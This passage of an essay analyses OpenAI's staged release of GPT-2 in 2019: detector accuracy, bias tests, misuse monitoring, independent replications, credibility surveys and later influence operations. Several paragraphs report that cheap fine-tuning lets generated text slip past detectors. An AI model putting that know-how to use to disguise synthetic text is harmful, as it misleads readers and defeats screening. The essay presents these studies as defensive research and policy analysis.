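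Detectors now have more trouble catching synthetic text than avoiding wrongly flagging human text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a new Meta model that anyone could download. The model had not been fine-tuned to disguise its output.

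Detection can fail almost completely when a model has been fine-tuned. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 tweets each, for between 3 cents and $26. They trained a detector on each model's own output, an advantage no real defender would have. It recognised tweets from OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o with 99.9% accuracy, and tweets from the fine-tuned version with 71.6%. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector used as sold, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than chance. Human readers were 54% accurate.

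Tweets are hard to classify because they are short, but fine-tuning also makes AI-written literary prose harder to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), detectors flagged 97% of the passages ChatGPT wrote in an author's style from instructions and examples alone. After ChatGPT was fine-tuned on that author's complete works, the detectors flagged 3%.

The most encouraging result, from *PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), partly vindicates Zellers and colleagues. A fine-tuned model still assigns probabilities to words much as its base model does, so the detector runs a text through three public base models and looks for those similarities. On paper abstracts and answers to questions, it scored above 96% on F1, a measure that counts both missed texts and false alarms, even though it had never seen text from the fine-tuned models in the test.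 This method is possible only because the developers of the base models released their weights. But it also depends on knowing the model family, and 96% is still well short of what OpenAI asked for in 2019. No result yet dependably answers yes to the Austin group's question of whether a detector still works after a model is fine-tuned.

### The bias probes

In OpenAI's rough tests for bias, GPT-2 usually described criminals as men. In the text it generated, male victims more often suffered shootings and beatings, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. Its text about God tended to be Christian. Given a sentence in Bangla, it usually produced unrelated English or strings of Bangla characters that formed no words.

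The researchers called these tests preliminary. GPT-2 mostly described police suspects as white or black, but they acknowledged that this might change if the opening said "criminal" instead of "suspect". They also compared some results with American crime statistics, such as men's 73% share of arrests in 2017. Such a comparison may explain where a pattern came from, but a model that repeats the pattern may still be unacceptable in, say, a tool that helps people write reports.

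OpenAI promised more research on bias in the following weeks, focused on the 774M model. Anyone could download that model by then, so the fuller study could still inform its users, though it was too late to affect the decision to release it.

### From little observed misuse to release

The findings on belief and detection both favoured caution, so the decision rested heavily on the good uses OpenAI had seen and on the fact that it had not seen misuse. Grammarly had published work on correcting grammar with GPT-2, Hugging Face had built a writing tool, and Deep TabNine, made by a former OpenAI intern, completed programmers' code. But all of these used the smaller models or the published method. OpenAI inferred that a larger model would bring further benefits. That was likely, but the examples did not show how much anyone needed one.

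The lack of observed misuse is stronger evidence the more likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Call that probability d. Monitors find nothing if nobody is misusing the model, but they also find nothing with probability 1 − d if somebody is. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds of misuse by 1 − d. For amateurs who boast on forums, d might be 0.8, and the odds would fall to a fifth of what they were, but for a discreet spammer d might be 0.1, and the odds would fall by only a tenth. These values are only illustrations. OpenAI published no estimate of d and kept secret the details that would help an outsider make one.

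The record was also short and covered weaker models. The 124M model had been public for six months and the 355M model for three. Solaiman and colleagues expected malicious groups to take time to build GPT-2 into their operations, so little misuse was likely to appear by August, whether or not more would follow.

Solaiman and colleagues wrote of "minimal evidence of misuse" in their introduction, but of "minimal potential for misuse" in their conclusion. The second claim is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with their own warning about the Reddit and Discord tools. Their evidence supports the first. It showed that the amateurs who had alarmed people in February were not doing much with the small models, which was a good reason to think the May release had not been a mistake.

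A better argument for the August release was that withholding the 774M model no longer protected much, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had reasoned this way in May, but Solaiman and colleagues did not list it among their grounds in August. They relied on continued observation instead, and OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774M model could lead it to reconsider releasing the 1.5B model. Withholding the larger model could not undo harm from the one already released, and it would not have kept much from a propagandist willing to discard bad drafts if the Cornell surveys were right about how credible the two models' best stories were.

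## Replication, partner results and the full model, August 2019 onward

OpenAI's plan to wait before publishing the 1.5B model could work only if other groups waited too. In its follow-up post of 20 August, OpenAI called such coordination "difficult, but possible". It wrote that nobody had yet published a model of that size and that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, two students at Brown University published a replication of the 1.5B model.

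### Who held back, and why

Solaiman and colleagues sounded less confident in the report OpenAI published on the same day as the post. They had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because researchers usually keep results private until a paper is out. Before announcing GPT-2 in February, they had not known whether or when other laboratories would publish something similar. They recommended that laboratories try out ways of telling one another about unpublished work, since the effect of publishing a model often depends on what others are about to publish.

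Both accounts can be true. OpenAI knew about the groups that had finished a model and were willing to talk, but little about any others. The groups least likely to cooperate were also the least likely to get in touch, so a few friendly conversations were weak evidence that the field would wait. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations, and that the talks required speaking candidly about proprietary systems.

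The companies that held back rarely gave the danger of GPT-2 as their reason. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing a large model first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people overemphasised the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

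Courtesy and fear of bad publicity can keep a group of companies to a shared decision to withhold a model for a few months. Companies can also enforce that decision because, as Shevlane points out, their researchers submit papers for internal review, and their lawyers and press officers worry about controversy. A university has little power to stop a student from uploading a file.

### Connor Leahy changes his mind

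Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first student to test this. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained a full-size model and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. The work had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power free through a programme for researchers; Leahy told Shevlane it was worth about $43,000.

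By the next day Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark and two or so of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, drawing on Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to release the model. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris did not think GPT-2 would do much harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build systems that could, and that by then the field should already be accustomed to letting people take their time over a release. Leahy agreed at once, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

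In an *Addendum* (2019) posted the same day, Leahy reported that his model was far weaker than OpenAI's. On LAMBADA it had a perplexity of 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. He doubted that its text generation was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld the model, partly because someone might use it as a head start on a better one, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

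The episode is still decent evidence that persuasion can work on someone outside the industry. But persuasion worked here because Leahy had announced his plan more than three weeks ahead and asked people to argue with him. OpenAI's case about the dangers of GPT-2 had not been enough to change his mind.

### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown with no previous experience in language modelling, gave no such warning when they published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and anyone could download its weights. According to Shevlane, it generally predicted text slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than the 774M model.

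Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the amount Jeremy Howard had estimated in February. Google again supplied the computing for free. The whole project used about $500,000 worth because the students trained ten versions, of which the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

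The students argued that OpenAI's policy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that their work had shown it was not. They said many other people could do the same, and that an attacker who did would have the full model before the researchers working on defenses. They also repeated Zellers and colleagues' argument that defenders need large models too.

The first argument is good but a little overstated. The students adapted GROVER's published code and got free computing through a contact at Brown who knew the head of Google's programme. A spammer would have had neither the contact nor the free computing, though the $50,000 cost would not have stopped a government. Google had its own reasons to support replications while some other companies were holding back their models. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing what its chips could do, and that for a while they were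 by far the easiest hardware on which to train a model like GPT-2. Google asked the students to release their model quietly.

OpenAI might have had a chance to talk the students out of publishing, as Leahy's friendlier critics had done with him. Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions but got no answer, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy staff that they planned to publish. OpenAI, which was recommending better communication, therefore did not learn of the replication beforehand.

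After 22 August, withholding the 1.5B weights no longer prevented public access to a model of roughly that quality. In September the GROVER team released its largest model, noting that several other large models were already public. The software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and let users specify the kind of text they wanted, such as a post from a forum about conspiracy theories. CTRL weakened the argument, made by critics of OpenAI in February, that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist. Salesforce discussed its release with the Partnership on AI, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

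Shevlane calls staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download something like the full GPT-2. That is close to what Eric Zelikman expected when he defended the policy in February. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

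### Cornell's October study

The main weakness of Cornell's summer surveys was that the researchers had picked the best stories by hand. The new study corrected this by using stories that nobody had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same New York Times article about the seized North Korean ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 respondents each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

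The mean credibility score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M and 6.91 for the 1.5B. The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the 0.19 gap between the larger two was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in its November release post that these results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model".

A result that is not significant means only that chance could have produced the gap. To see how little that rules out, suppose that individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess for the sake of illustration. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is then

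2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The two models might be equally credible, or the step from 774M to 1.5B might be nearly as large as the step from 355M to 774M. If the true difference were exactly 0.19, a survey of this size would detect it only about one time in six. Detecting it reliably would take some 1,700 readers per model.

Kreps and McCain did not do this calculation, but they wrote that the difference would presumably become significant with more respondents. They also noticed that the larger model received more high scores. Nineteen readers gave a 1.5B story full marks and another 19 gave one a 9, compared with 14 and 14 for the 774M. Someone generating thousands of stories without checking them would care about how many turn out well, and the larger model received about a third more of these high scores. With so few readers,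 that gap could also be chance.

OpenAI's description of the improvement as low is therefore a fair best guess, but the study could not establish it. All the stories also came from one opening sentence on one subject. The readers' comments suggest that many did not read very critically. Many complained that they could not follow the logic, and one noticed that a 355M story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

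### Extremist text, and the two missing partners

CTEC, the terrorism research centre at Middlebury, fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and their output mostly kept to that ideology, although they sometimes repeated views that the source texts had quoted only to attack. CTEC measured this by comparing characteristic words and sorting the texts into topics. These methods can show that a text sounds like a movement's propaganda, but not whether it would persuade anyone. CTEC planned to survey experts and ordinary readers to find out more.

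The centre then ran the output through GROVER's detector, which had not been trained on text from these models. In a small sample, the detector missed most of the output and did much worse than on text from the ordinary GPT-2. But it almost never flagged human writing, so CTEC's researchers argued that flags on even one or two per cent of an account's posts are grounds for suspicion.

Whether a detector can identify a synthetic account depends on how rarely it flags human posts. Suppose one human account and one synthetic account have 1,000 posts each, and the detector flags 2% of synthetic posts. If it wrongly flags one human post in 1,000, the synthetic account gets about 20 flags and the human account gets about one, so an investigator can tell them apart. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the human account gets about 10 flags, and a suspicious investigator would accuse many innocent people.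 A small sample of human posts cannot distinguish between these two error rates.

OpenAI had said that a finding like this might change its plans, but this one did not, perhaps because CTEC had not compared model sizes. An extremist could already fine-tune the 774M model, and the study did not estimate how much more the 1.5B model would help.

The November report contains no results from the other two partners. Solaiman and colleagues still described Oregon's bias probes as under development, and had dropped their August hope of using them to document the 1.5B model. OpenAI relied on its own tests, which it acknowledged were not comprehensive. These tests found no significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models in gender, racial or religious bias, though the larger model was better at handling a language in a non-Latin script. The lack of results from Austin mattered more to the decision,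 because its researchers were studying whether detectors still work after fine-tuning, and CTEC's small experiment had just suggested that they might not.

### The full model

OpenAI released the 1.5B weights on 5 November 2019, with the revised report. The report defended the release, and its authors now included Kreps, McCain and three CTEC researchers, who had supplied the outside evidence. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen were thanked in the acknowledgements for their comments.

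The revised report added the Cornell and CTEC studies as appendices. It also changed the August conclusion of "minimal potential for misuse" to "minimal evidence of planned misuse", a claim that the authors' monitoring could support.

OpenAI also published a new detector, which caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's text. Its researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training text. They found that a detector was more reliable when trained on the larger models' output and on text sampled in several ways. OpenAI did not think 95% was enough for a detector working alone, and it admitted that publishing the detector would help people evade it. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) lists RoBERTa among the models developed with OpenWebText, the public substitute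 for GPT-2's training text that the Brown replicators created. By early 2023 OpenWebText was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model. Its output seemed only slightly more credible than the 774M model's, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and having the weights would help people study how to detect generated text. OpenAI had come across talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that larger language models had appeared since August, but wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

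An OpenAI employee told Shevlane more bluntly that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. That was probably the best reason for it. The evidence on misuse had improved only slightly, since the 774M model had been public for just eleven weeks. For nearly all of that time, while OpenAI tested a procedure for withholding a model, people could download an equivalent elsewhere.

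### Later releases

Some large companies were cautious for a while afterwards. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter language model. Shevlane found that they did so quietly, and could not interview the researchers.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in 2020, it kept the weights private and let developers use the model only through an online interface. GPT-3 also cost far more to train, too much for students with borrowed computers to replicate it. OpenAI did stage a release of weights again with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, publishing larger versions over 2021 and 2022. But when it returned to open-weight language models with gpt-oss in August 2025, it published both sizes on the same day. It had first fine-tuned the larger one to see how dangerous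 an attacker could make it. Because released weights cannot be recalled, this seems a better test than releasing a small model and watching forums for misuse, which depends on attackers showing themselves.

Cost was no longer a barrier to training a model of GPT-2's class by 2024, when anyone could do it for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Willison was writing about an essay in which Jack Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, looked back on the 2019 decision. Clark applied a lesson from financial trading, that a person can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when.

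Some of what OpenAI feared has since happened, with much better models. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and ran a sham research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough that officials publicly denied them. The Iranian operators, OpenAI reported, posed as seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media, which most closely match the mass-produced text that people worried about in 2019, seem to have attracted little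 notice.

Both groups combined generated text with older methods, using a front organisation or false identities to make people trust the source. OpenAI could describe these operations because both groups used its own service. It cannot see how people use downloaded weights, so public cases probably understate the misuse of open models.
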